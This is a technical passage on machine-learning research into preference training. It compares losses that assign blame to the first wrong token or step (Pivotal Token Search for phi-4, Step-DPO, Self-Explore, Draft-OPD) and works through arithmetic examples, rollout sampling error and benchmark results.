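Definitions based on value also vary. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) places the error at the first step where the estimated validity of the reasoning drops below 0.5. If a prefix value falls from 0.90 to 0.70, then to 0.55 and 0.45, this threshold selects the third step, even though the fall there is the smallest.

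### Six hard cases

The accepted output in the table is "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107" unless the first column shows a different one.

| Case | Rejected output | First difference | First error | Largest fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless wording (accepted output opens with "Sure,") | Certainly, 17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 5 = 117 | Certainly | 112 | 112 |
| Reordered steps (accepted output starts with 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 42) | 7 × 6 = 42, 10 × 6 = 60, 42 + 60 = 112, … | 7 | 112 | 112 |
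| Same number, other tokens | 17 × 6 = 102 (as "10" and "2"), and 102 + 5 = 108 | 10 | 108 | 108 |
| Valid but fragile method | 17 × 6 = 20 × 6 − 3 × 6 = 120 − 18 = 112, … | 20 | 112 | 20 or 112 |
| Error later corrected | 17 × 6 = 112. No, 17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 108 | 112 | 112 | 112 or 108 |
| Two independent errors | 17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 5 = 118 | 112 | 112 | 112 |

The first difference between two responses may be harmless wording. If the accepted response opens with "Sure" and the rejected one opens with "Certainly" and later makes a multiplication error, a loss restricted to the first difference would teach the model to write "Sure" instead of "Certainly", and nothing about multiplication. If both words are equally common in accepted outputs, the effect should fade over a large dataset, but the model still learns nothing useful from the pair.

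The two outputs order their steps differently, so they differ from the first token, but both reach 60 and 42. A program could compare the intermediate results in each output regardless of order, following Cho and colleagues' idea of shared checkpoints. Here, the first result that appears only in the rejected output is 112. This comparison only works if the program can extract the results, and a different valid method would still produce different intermediate results.

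A model can sometimes write identical text with different tokens. A program that compares token IDs then reports a difference even though the text is the same. It can avoid this by comparing characters and mapping the first mismatch back to a token.

The chance of success can fall more when the model chooses a valid but error-prone method than when it makes the actual mistake. Suppose the chance is 0.9 before the model chooses to subtract, 0.4 after that choice because it often makes mistakes when subtracting, and close to zero after the mistake, "112". The choice of method lowers the chance by 0.5, and the mistake lowers it by only about 0.4. In general, a valid choice causes the largest fall if it more than halves the chance of success and a single later step then brings it close to zero.

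Whether the choice deserves blame depends on the purpose. Under the guidelines in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that takes a logical approach is acceptable even if it leads in the wrong direction, which makes sense for checking reasoning. If the aim is to make this model succeed more often, steering it away from a method it handles badly could be useful, though that preference may become outdated once the model learns to subtract.

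**Error later corrected.** The first error, "112", did not cause the wrong answer here, because the model corrected it before making a second mistake, "108". If the model usually corrects a wrong product, "112" might lower the chance of success only from 0.9 to 0.7, whereas "108" would lower it from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

Corrections also mislead automated judges. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied judges that see only the steps up to the one under review. These judges located the first error in 49.2% of cases and placed it at the wrong step in 37.6%. When the judge could also read the later steps, the share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7%, largely because the judge stopped penalising detours that the later reasoning used.

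"112 + 5 = 118" is a second, independent error, because it is wrong even if 112 is taken as given. The chance of success had almost reached zero by then, so it could hardly fall further, and none of the three definitions finds this error. *AutoPRM* marks everything after the first significant error as incorrect, whereas *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, allows several errors in one protocol and doesn't mark an unchanged later step as wrong just because an earlier one was. Its convention would flag "118" but not the "117" of the original worked pair.

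DPO's own token scores can distinguish between two errors. In the coloured summary, the false job title stood out even though the false salary came before it.

### When the better token takes the blame

An estimate of a token's value uses many continuations, but a preference pair contains only one continuation of each token. A good token can therefore end up in the rejected output because the text after it happened to be bad.

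Take two valid ways to work out 17 × 6. The model reaches the right final answer 70% of the time if it starts with "10" (10 × 6 + 7 × 6) and 60% of the time if it starts with "20" (20 × 6 − 3 × 6). Someone samples one output of each kind and keeps the pair only if exactly one is right:

- "10" succeeds and "20" fails with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.
- "20" succeeds and "10" fails with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

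The usable pairs make up 0.46 of the total, and in 0.18/0.46, or 39%, of them the better token is in the rejected output.

This averages out with enough pairs. The difference between the two probabilities, 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, equals the difference in value between the two tokens, and the same holds for any pair of success rates. A DPO loss containing only the two divergent tokens reaches its minimum over these pairs at a margin of log(0.28/0.18), or 0.44, in favour of "10". It takes about 80 usable pairs for the majority for "10" to be two standard errors above an even split. A dataset rarely contains 80 pairs for one prefix, so the averaging has to happen across similar prompts. A model trained repeatedly on a small set may memorise the unlucky pairs instead.

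Whole-sequence DPO gives the same divergent token a negative coefficient, so suffix truncation doesn't cause this problem. However, the whole-sequence loss also penalises the later error that made the output fail.

### Text comparison and human labels

Comparing two texts takes almost no computation and always finds the first difference, but it can't show whether that difference matters. Finding the first error requires a person or program to follow the reasoning.

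*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels. After filtering, it has about 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Most labels come from incorrect solutions, though many steps in those solutions are correct. The project accepted only labellers who agreed with its reference labels at least 75% of the time, a threshold that allows many mistakes. Zheng and colleagues note that solutions in the second phase of PRM800K's test set stop at the earliest error, so they contain no evidence about later steps.

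ProcessBench gives a judge 3,400 solutions and tests whether it can identify the earliest wrong step in each, or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as errors. A later step can follow validly from a wrong number and still not lead to the correct answer.

Even experts found it hard to locate the first error. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and could consult reference solutions. Three examined each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The benchmark left out the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed, so it lacks many of the solutions where the location is most doubtful. Among the wrong solutions that remained in the Omni-MATH set, the first three annotators had agreed on the location in only 47.8%.

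Agreement can be lower still where a step has no checkable result. *PRO-Step* (2026) labels the steps of systems that search documents before answering. When a second model checked these labels, Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning.

### Model judges

A general language model prompted to find the earliest mistake can replace the human labeller, and so can a process reward model, a network trained to score each step. ProcessBench summarises their performance in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on wrong solutions and the accuracy on correct ones.

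The 2024 scores in the table come from Zheng and colleagues, and GPRM's comes from its own developers. The others come from *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reran several judges on ProcessBench and introduced a similar test for science and logic.

| Judge | Kind | F1 without long reasoning | F1 with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | prompted model | 61.9 | – |
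| o1-mini (2024) | prompted model | – | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | process reward model | 78.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | prompted model | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | prompted model | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash (2026) | prompted model | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | process reward model | – | 75.8 |

The highest score in the table is the oldest one for a reasoning model. This is only weak evidence that judges have stopped improving, because the studies used different set-ups, and part of the remaining gap may come from disputable labels and different ideas of what counts as an error.

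Accuracy on wrong solutions matters more than F1 for placing a cut in a rejected output, because most rejected solutions are wrong. GPRM-14B finds the first error in 72.5% of the wrong Omni-MATH solutions, and o1-mini finds it in 74.8%. Even with these judges, about one cut in four would be misplaced or missing.

The two kinds of judge tend to make opposite mistakes. On wrong solutions in the science and logic test, GPT-5.5 without long reasoning flagged a step before the true error in 41.7% of cases and missed that error in 18.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged too early in 16.6% and missed the error in 56.7%. An early flag puts the penalty on a sound step, while a miss leaves the wrong step unpenalised or moves the cut to a later step. Sun and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of judge.

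Judges are also much weaker outside mathematics. On the science and logic test, Gemini-3.8-flash with long reasoning had the best average F1 score, 64.4, while the best process reward model reached only 37.4. The evidence for a truncated loss that depends on a judge to find the error is therefore much stronger in mathematics than in other subjects.

### Rollouts and their sampling error

Rollouts estimate the prefix value directly. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the estimate is the share of completions with the correct final answer (*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, 2025). This requires a way to check final answers, but nobody has to read the steps.

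In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of step labels by training a process reward model on each and testing it on ProcessBench. The model trained on rollout labels had an F1 score of 40.1 and the one trained on a model judge's labels had 46.5, both on the same 860,000 samples. The model trained on human labels had 56.5 with only 264,000 samples. Keeping only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge placed the error at the same step left about 40% of the data.

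These results show that rollouts are poor at finding the first error, but ProcessBench doesn't measure how well they find a fall in value. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction between a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, and rollouts, which estimate what will happen later. Some of the disagreement between rollouts and the judge is therefore to be expected, since methods can be fragile and errors can be corrected later.

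The rest is sampling noise. The team sampled eight completions per step and, in one version, counted a step as correct if any succeeded. Under that rule, a wrong step with a 2% chance of recovery per completion is still labelled correct 15% of the time. A sound step from which the model succeeds only 20% of the time is labelled wrong 17% of the time.

Steps can also be judged by the relative change in the success rate. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write software tests, divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it and passes the step if the ratio is above a threshold. Human reviewers inspected 450 of the step labels in a separate evaluation set and corrected 46, or about 10%.

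The sampling error of a comparison between two prefixes is easy to calculate. With $N$ rollouts from each and true values $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the estimated difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

If the chances of success at two prefixes are 0.6 and 0.4, and each is estimated from 64 rollouts, the standard error of the difference is 0.087, so the gap of 0.2 is about 2.3 standard errors. With eight rollouts at each prefix, the gap is only 0.8 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting a gap of 0.1 as reliably as one of 0.2 takes about four times as many rollouts.

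Searching a whole output makes this harder. An output of 50 tokens has 51 prefixes, so running 64 rollouts from each requires 3,264 continuations. Even if the true value stays at 0.5 throughout, an estimated fall of 0.2 or more will appear by chance about 0.6 times per output on average. The largest estimated fall is also likely to be an overestimate, because picking the largest of many noisy estimates favours those inflated by chance.

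OmegaPRM, a 2024 method, reduces the number of rollouts with a binary search. It first tests the prefix that ends halfway through the solution. If some rollouts from there succeed, the search moves to the later half, and if none do, it moves to the earlier half. For 50 tokens this takes about six tests, or 384 rollouts at 64 each. The search works if the chance of success falls once and stays low, but an error that the model later corrects can send it to the wrong half.

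Models can also estimate value without rollouts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scores the text at the end of each step with a reward model and treats a large enough drop from the previous score as an error. Other methods use the network's hidden states to look for the point where the response goes wrong. Both approaches need far less compute than sampling, but they replace sampling error with the scoring network's mistakes.

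Testing only the first difference in a preference pair takes fewer rollouts. Sampling 64 continuations after "102" and 64 after "112" takes 128 rollouts and shows whether the two tokens differ in value. These two would, but "Sure" and "Certainly" would have about the same value, so a designer could drop that pair or look for a later point. Pivotal Token Search goes further and builds its pairs around tokens that rollouts have already shown to change the value.

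## Losses restricted to the divergent token or step

Masking the shared prefix doesn't concentrate DPO's penalty on the mistake, because the prefix cancels anyway. To do that, a designer has to shorten the outputs. The usual way is to move the shared prefix into the prompt and compare only what comes next. Write $x'$ for the prompt followed by the shared prefix, and $u^+$ and $u^-$ for the next token or step of the accepted and rejected outputs. The loss is then

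$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^+\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^+\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^-\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^-\mid x')}\right)$$

This is ordinary DPO with a longer prompt and shorter outputs, so existing training code works unchanged. The cut resembles the early update in parsing, except that the pair usually comes from a fixed dataset rather than a search with the current weights. These methods differ in the length of $u$ and in how they choose the cut.

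### One token against one token

In the worked pair, $x'$ is "What is 17 × 6 + 5? 17 × 6 =" and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(102\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(112\mid x')}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(102\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(112\mid x')}\right]\right)$$

The loss depends only on the odds of "102" against "112", relative to the same odds under the reference model. Both probabilities come from the same next-token distribution, so one pass over $x'$ gives them. The gradient pushes the raw score of "102" up and that of "112" down by equal amounts, and does not directly push any other token's score.

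Suppose the reference model gives "102" a probability of 0.5, "112" a probability of 0.3, and other numbers the remaining 0.2. If training raises the margin to 0.5 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of "102" over "112" grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. When only those two raw scores move, "102" rises to 0.964, "112" falls to 0.004, and the other numbers together fall to about 0.03. The loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.47. With a 50-token suffix, whole-sequence DPO could reach a loss of 0.007 while the model still wrote "112" 30% of the time.

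A real network also moves the scores of other tokens, so single-token pairs can still suffer likelihood displacement.

If $u$ is a whole step, the original problem remains on a smaller scale, because DPO gives every token after the first difference within the step the same coefficient, whether that token is the wrong number or one of the words around it.

### Why phi-4 trained on single tokens

Microsoft Research used single-token preference pairs to train phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe the method for finding these pairs, Pivotal Token Search, in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. They argue that success often depends on a few tokens, which a loss over complete outputs treats like all the others.

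Their example is a GPT-4o solution to a competition mathematics problem. After every token they sampled 529 completions and counted how many reached the right answer. The chance of success was 0.31 at the start. It rose sharply when the model wrote "negative" instead of its most likely word, "product", then dropped when it wrote "(a" instead of its usual "(b". At this sample size, a change of 0.2 is more than six standard errors, so sampling noise can't explain jumps that large.

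If DPO used this solution as a full-length accepted output, it would reward "(a", the token that put the answer at risk, more strongly than "negative". "(a" had a probability of 0.12 and "negative" had 0.31, so at equal coefficients the pushes on their raw scores are 0.88 and 0.69. Many other tokens in the solution were less probable than "negative" without affecting success, and Abdin and colleagues expect the gradients from those tokens to drown out the useful signal.

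They also argue that comparing individual next-token log-probabilities means little once two texts have diverged substantially, so the signal should come from the first tokens after the split. DPO adds up each output's log-ratios before comparing them, so it doesn't compare the texts position by position, but the objection still holds in another form. The pair offers an alternative to the rejected continuation at "17 × 6 =", but none to "117" after "112 + 5 =", because the accepted output never reaches that text.

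### How the search finds a pivotal token

The search needs an automatic check of success, such as a known answer for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for code. It starts with the complete output as one segment and estimates the prefix value at both ends by sampling completions. If the two values differ by less than a set threshold, the search drops the segment. Otherwise it splits the segment and repeats the process on each part. A single token that changes the value by at least the threshold is pivotal.

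Here is the search on the rejected output "17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 5 = 117", with a threshold of 0.2, invented values and each split as near the middle as possible:

| Segment | Value before | Value after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| all twelve tokens | 0.50 | 0.00 | split |
| 17 × 6 = 112 , | 0.50 | 0.02 | split |
| and 112 + 5 = 117 | 0.02 | 0.00 | drop |
| 17 × 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | drop |
| = 112 , | 0.50 | 0.02 | split |
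| = | 0.50 | 0.50 | drop |
| 112 , | 0.50 | 0.02 | split |
| 112 | 0.50 | 0.02 | **pivotal** |
| , | 0.02 | 0.02 | drop |

The program needs values at six prefixes instead of thirteen, and the saving grows with the length of the output.

The search can miss pivotal tokens whose effects offset each other. Suppose the value falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at "112" and rises to 0.6 when the model corrects itself. A segment that covers both changes shows a difference of only 0.1, so the search drops it. Abdin and colleagues say the method finds every pivotal token if the value moves in nearly one direction over the solution. They also say it finds only pivotal tokens, but this assumes accurate estimates, because with few completions per prefix, noise can push an ordinary token over the threshold.

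### Building the pairs

For each pivotal token, the text before it becomes the prompt. The accepted output is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected output is a single token that lowers it. Both can come from completions the search has already sampled, so finding the second token requires no further sampling. In the worked pair, some completions from "17 × 6 =" would begin with "102" and others with "112".

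Abdin and colleagues used only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard questions. For example, if a model solves a question 95% of the time, at most one output in five can reach a prefix with a value of 0.75 or less. Outputs that reach such a prefix fail at least a quarter of the time, so if more than a fifth of outputs reached one, the overall failure rate would exceed 5%.

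The resulting pairs often contain no mistake. In one algebra problem, the model could multiply both sides by each denominator in turn or cross-multiply. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeded more often with cross-multiplication, so the pair favours it. In a physics question, the accepted text after "Given" was "the vibrational frequency" and the rejected text was "that the potential interactions". Only the first word of each is in the loss, so training makes "the" more probable than "that". This can help only because the network's prediction depends on the whole question, since a general preference for "the" over "that" would be useless.

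### The phi-4 ablation

The developers first trained phi-4 on good answers, then ran one round of DPO on pivotal pairs and another on full-length pairs. They also tested a model that skipped the pivotal round:

| Benchmark | Supervised model | Pivotal pairs only | Full-length pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
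| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| ArenaHard (user requests, model judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

On MATH, the pivotal pairs added 3.4 points to the supervised model's score, while the full-length pairs added 0.5 when used alone and nothing when used after the pivotal pairs. The difference between the two kinds of data was much smaller on GPQA, where the gap of 1.2 points amounts to two or three of the 198 questions in the version used to evaluate phi-4. The full-length pairs did better on ArenaHard, which Abdin and colleagues link to the benchmark's use of GPT-4 as judge. The two rounds together scored highest there.

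The gap is widest on DROP, where the score rose 3.3 points after pivotal training and fell 11.0 after full-length training. The fall may reflect the form of the answers more than reading ability. Abdin and colleagues consider their DROP score misleading. The judge for the full-length pairs also rewarded style and detail, which could encourage answers that an automatic scorer handles badly.

These results show that the pivotal pairs were useful, but not that cutting the outputs made them useful, because the two rounds differed in almost every other way. The pivotal round had about 250,000 pairs: roughly 133,000 from multiple-choice questions, 77,000 from mathematics, 38,000 from code and 3,000 on safety and unknown facts. The full-length round had about 850,000. Its prompts came from public instruction datasets and safety collections, and its outputs from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself.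 GPT-4o labelled those pairs by scoring accuracy, style and detail, whereas labels for the pivotal pairs came from known answers and tests.

The closest to a controlled comparison is between the model trained only on the full-length round and the model trained on both rounds. Adding pivotal pairs raised MATH by 2.8 points, GPQA by 3.7 and ArenaHard by 5.6, but the model with both rounds also received more training and more verified data. A direct test would be to pair the completions that pass through "102" and "112" as full-length outputs and train a second model on exactly those pairs.

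The losses differ even more in number of tokens than in number of pairs. Each single-token pair contributes only two tokens, for a total of about half a million. At a few hundred tokens per output, the full-length round would have had several hundred million. The gain on MATH is striking for so few tokens, although finding the pivotal pairs also required sampling a great many completions.

### Step-DPO

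A step is a more natural unit than a token when a person or a model judge has to find the error. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, build their pairs for mathematics in three stages:

1. **Collect errors.** The model solves problems with known answers. The prompt makes it label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the program keeps the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
2. **Find the first wrong step.** A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order. The first incorrect one becomes the rejected step, and the correct steps before it join the prompt.
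3. **Sample a replacement.** The model continues several times from those correct steps. The program keeps continuations that reach the right answer and takes only their next step as the accepted one. A further check removes replacements that are themselves wrong.

The model generates both the accepted and rejected steps, and the judge only locates errors. Lai and colleagues found that accepted steps generated by the model worked better than those written by people or GPT-4. The model assigns a much lower probability to text from other sources, and the researchers argue that weak gradients make such text hard to learn.

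About 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training updates produced these changes in accuracy:

| Starting model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, supervised | 52.9 → 54.1 | 86.7 → 86.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, supervised | 54.8 → 55.8 | 88.2 → 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5 32B, supervised | 54.9 → 56.9 | 90.0 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, supervised | 56.9 → 59.5 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| Qwen2 72B, supervised | 61.7 → 64.7 | 92.9 → 93.9 |
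| Qwen2 72B Instruct | 69.4 → 70.8 | 92.4 → 94.0 |

Every MATH score rose, and the larger supervised models gained more. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so the smallest Qwen model's one-point gain means 50 more correct answers, which could be due to chance. The 72-billion-parameter model's three-point gain is less likely to be.

These gains over a supervised starting point show that the extra training helped, but the comparison with whole-output DPO matters more here. Lai and colleagues report that ordinary DPO brought only marginal gains on long mathematical problems. In their validation tests, it was poor at telling accepted from rejected outputs, and the margin between the two stopped growing early in training. A larger margin under Step-DPO is not by itself evidence of better mathematics, because the two methods' margins are computed over different amounts of text.

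Step-DPO argues that rejecting a whole solution penalises good early steps, because most wrong solutions begin correctly. This applies when the two solutions differ from the start, but when they share their early steps word for word, the terms for those steps cancel in the DPO loss. Step-DPO therefore makes two changes at once by building pairs that branch just before the error and cutting both outputs after one step. Training with ordinary DPO on full-length versions of the same branched pairs would separate the effects of these changes.

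The published data make such a test possible. According to *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2024), the released set of about 10,000 pairs can also be used to train on complete answers. The DPO model in that paper was trained on this set, but the Step-DPO model came already trained from Lai and colleagues, so the two models did not have the same training set-up.

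An example from Lai and colleagues shows that a step can still be too large a unit. The problem is to find the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step adds multiples of 12 until the number is positive, and writes −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30. The sum is actually 15, which gives the correct remainder of 3, so only the "30" is wrong. The accepted step uses long division and begins with different words, so the loss penalises the whole description of a valid method along with the one wrong sum.

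### Self-Explore

In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) locate the faulty step without a judge. They define the "first pit" as the first step from which the model can no longer reach the right answer. To find it, they sample four completions after each step of a wrong solution and mark the first step after which all four fail.

Training begins with supervised learning on the dataset's solutions. The model then generates 100 solutions to each training problem, and a copy of the original model is trained on the correct ones. This copy is the reference model for DPO and is also used for exploration.

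The whole-output baseline pairs each correct solution with the wrong solution farthest from it in edit distance. Self-Explore then converts each pair so that the question and the steps before the pit become the prompt, and the pit alone becomes the rejected output. The accepted output is a complete, correct continuation of that prompt. If the pit is the first step, the original correct solution remains the accepted output.

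The two sides therefore differ in length. In the worked pair, the accepted side would be "102, and 102 + 5 = 107" and the rejected side would be only the step with "112". Hwang and colleagues want to reward everything that leads to the right answer without penalising later steps that may follow logically from the mistake. They fear that making such steps less likely would make the model less coherent.

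Self-Explore beat whole-output DPO on both GSM8K and MATH for all three models tested (Mistral, Llemma and DeepSeek-Math, each with about 7 billion parameters). The same held for Mistral when IPO or KTO replaced the DPO loss. For DeepSeek-Math on MATH, whole-output DPO raised the starting model's score only from 34.82 to 34.92, while Self-Explore raised it to 37.68.

### Which side to cut

For DeepSeek-Math, Hwang and colleagues also varied the two sides of the pair separately:

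| Accepted side | Rejected side | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete solution | complete solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| complete continuation | first pit only | **78.47** | **37.68** |
| one step | first pit only | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| complete continuation | first pit and all later steps | 75.89 | 36.82 |

The second and fourth rows use the same prompts and accepted text, and differ only in whether the loss includes the steps after the pit. Leaving those steps out (suffix truncation) raised the score by 2.58 points on GSM8K and 0.86 on MATH, or 34 problems out of 1,319 and 43 out of 5,000. If the scores are treated as independent, these gains are about 1.6 and 0.9 standard errors. With only one score per setting, they could be ordinary variation between training runs.

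Cutting the accepted side to its first correct step had the opposite effect. It lowered scores by 2.73 points on GSM8K and 1.92 on MATH, leaving the model barely ahead of whole-output DPO. This setup, in the third row, is the closest to Step-DPO, so Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that Step-DPO may discard useful training signal on the accepted side.

The shape of the loss may explain the asymmetry. Raising the probability of accepted tokens can increase the margin only by a limited amount, because no probability can exceed 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, 50 accepted tokens each starting at probability 0.8 can add at most 1.1 to the margin. Lowering the probability of rejected tokens can increase the margin without limit, so a long rejected suffix can satisfy the loss while the mistake remains. A long accepted suffix mostly acts as extra supervised training on a correct solution. Some of Self-Explore's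 gain may therefore come from having more accepted than rejected text, rather than from penalising the right step.

The exact location of the pit seemed to matter little. When Hwang and colleagues sampled 32 completions per step instead of four, the average pit in Mistral's MATH solutions moved from step 1.86 to step 3.13, but accuracy only changed from 17.48 to 17.10. They suggest that it can be right to discourage a step from which success is possible but unlikely. Sampling four completions can discourage such steps, because if the model succeeds 20% of the time from a step, all four fail 41% of the time.

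The choice of explorer made somewhat more difference. In a smaller test with 5,800 pairs, Mistral scored 66.64 on GSM8K after whole-output DPO and 68.46 after exploring with its own completions. It scored only 66.79 with DeepSeek-Math as explorer, although DeepSeek-Math solves more problems. GPT-4, which identified the first wrong step directly and wrote the correction, gave the best result, 69.14.

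Early in the project, Hwang and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when the rejected solutions included their closing statement. The model began to end its solutions with random answers that contradicted its own reasoning. They blamed the clash between "The answer is X" in one solution of a pair and "The answer is Y" in the other, and removed the conclusion from every rejected solution. They give no scores for this failure, but it is the kind of harm one would expect from penalising "117" after "112 + 5 =". Removing the conclusions also meant that their whole-output baseline was already slightly truncated, which probably made it stronger.

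The gains apply mainly when the model answers only once. Both DPO and Self-Explore made the solutions less varied. When DeepSeek-Math was sampled several times on each MATH problem and the most common answer was used, the model trained only on correct solutions overtook Self-Explore at six samples, and the ordinary supervised model overtook it at 15.

### Later step-level methods

Later work has mostly changed how the steps are labelled. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) runs Step-DPO with labels from a process reward model, trained on 3,600 of the model's own reasoning chains. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses the same loss but compares the best and worst candidates for the next step, then repeats this with the improved model. The worst candidate doesn't have to be an error, so this method can build a pair at any point in a solution.

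Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), object that Step-DPO ignores every step but one and depends on people or GPT-4 to find it. *CPL* (2024) argues that pairs built around the first error may be accurate but cover too little of the space of possible solutions. Such pairs teach the model to correct errors in the approaches it already uses but rarely show it new ones.

*GPO* (2025) gives a theoretical account of what a step-level loss learns. Suppose both candidate steps come from the reference model, and the preference between them depends on their advantages under that model. The theorem equates the optimum of per-step DPO with that of a form of reinforcement learning in which each step has a weight of $\exp(A/\beta)$. Solving that problem at one prefix gives

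$$\pi(u\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid x')\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x',u)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the earlier case, the model writes "102" half the time and a wrong number such as "112" the other half, with advantages of +0.48 and −0.48. The per-step loss lowers the probability of the wrong number from 0.5 to 0.28 with $\beta$ at 1, and to 0.00007 with $\beta$ at 0.1. At the lower $\beta$, the scaled log-ratio of "112" is −0.89. It was only −0.32 at the optimum of whole-output DPO, because the optimal model could usually repair the mistake and most of the blame moved to the suffix. The per-step loss avoids this shift because its advantages are those of the reference model, which rarely repairs the mistake.

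The equivalence requires preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the weaker step is sometimes preferred. In pivotal pairs and Step-DPO pairs, the better step is always preferred, so the loss has no finite minimum and how far the odds move depends on the amount of training.

In *GPO*'s experiments, the DPO version of the method beat ordinary DPO in all seven benchmark columns, by 1.05 to 6.67 points. The largest gap, 26.67 against 20.00, would be only two problems on a test of 30. The theorem describes a conceptual per-step variant, so these scores are stronger evidence for training at critical steps than for stopping after one step.

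### Faulty spans in code

Code is well suited to localised blame because tests can show whether a change repairs a program. The faulty span is the part of the program that the fix changes. If a fix turns `range(n - 1)` into `range(n)`, the span is "- 1", and both versions may continue with the same hundred lines. Whole-sequence DPO includes these shared lines in the loss, which puts such near-identical pairs at risk of likelihood displacement.

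A mask over faulty tokens can't handle bugs caused by missing code. If a program fails because it lacks a check for an empty list, the rejected version contains no faulty token to penalise. A next-token pair can handle this case because, where the check belongs, the accepted token begins an `if` statement and the rejected token begins whatever the faulty program has instead.

The pivotal pairs for phi-4 included about 16,000 from Python and 22,000 from C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust. One pair came from a task in which each number must be either double the previous one or a third of it. After a condition that tested for doubling, the accepted code began "other % 3", a test for divisibility by three, and the rejected code began "num * 2". The loss compared only the first tokens of these two continuations.

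For code, Abdin and colleagues found no clear advantage for pivotal training over training on full-length pairs. Each used alone, pivotal training scored 81.6 on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and full-length training scored 81.5. On a version with stricter tests, the scores were 81.9 and 81.4. HumanEval has 164 problems, so both gaps amount to less than one problem. Since the full-length round had more than three times as many pairs overall, similar scores may still favour the restricted loss.

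For software agents, the equivalent of a faulty span is a bad action. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which changes individual steps of a failed run to find which ones caused the failure. CausalFlow then pairs each harmful step with a correction it has validated.

### The first rejected token in draft models

Research on speeding up text generation provides a clean comparison between applying the loss to one token and applying it to a whole rejected suffix. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes a block of tokens, and a large target model checks the block in one pass. The target model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and discards the rest. The more tokens it accepts per block, the faster the system runs.

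Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-OPD*, train the draft model on its own proposals. At every position, the loss measures how far the draft model's next-token distribution is from the target model's. The standard method includes the first rejected token and all later tokens in the block. In an ablation, Lei and colleagues kept the loss on accepted tokens but removed every rejected token after the first:

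| Benchmark | All rejected tokens | First rejected token only |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.57 | 6.57 |
| GSM8K | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| AIME25 | 6.32 | 6.36 |
| HumanEval (code) | 6.12 | 6.14 |
| MBPP (code) | 5.73 | 5.81 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 6.07 | 6.08 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 4.44 | 4.32 |
| Average accepted length | 5.95 | 5.94 |

The tokens after the first rejected one contributed almost nothing. Lei and colleagues conclude that the first rejected token holds most of the useful error signal, and note that a program could save computation by stopping there.

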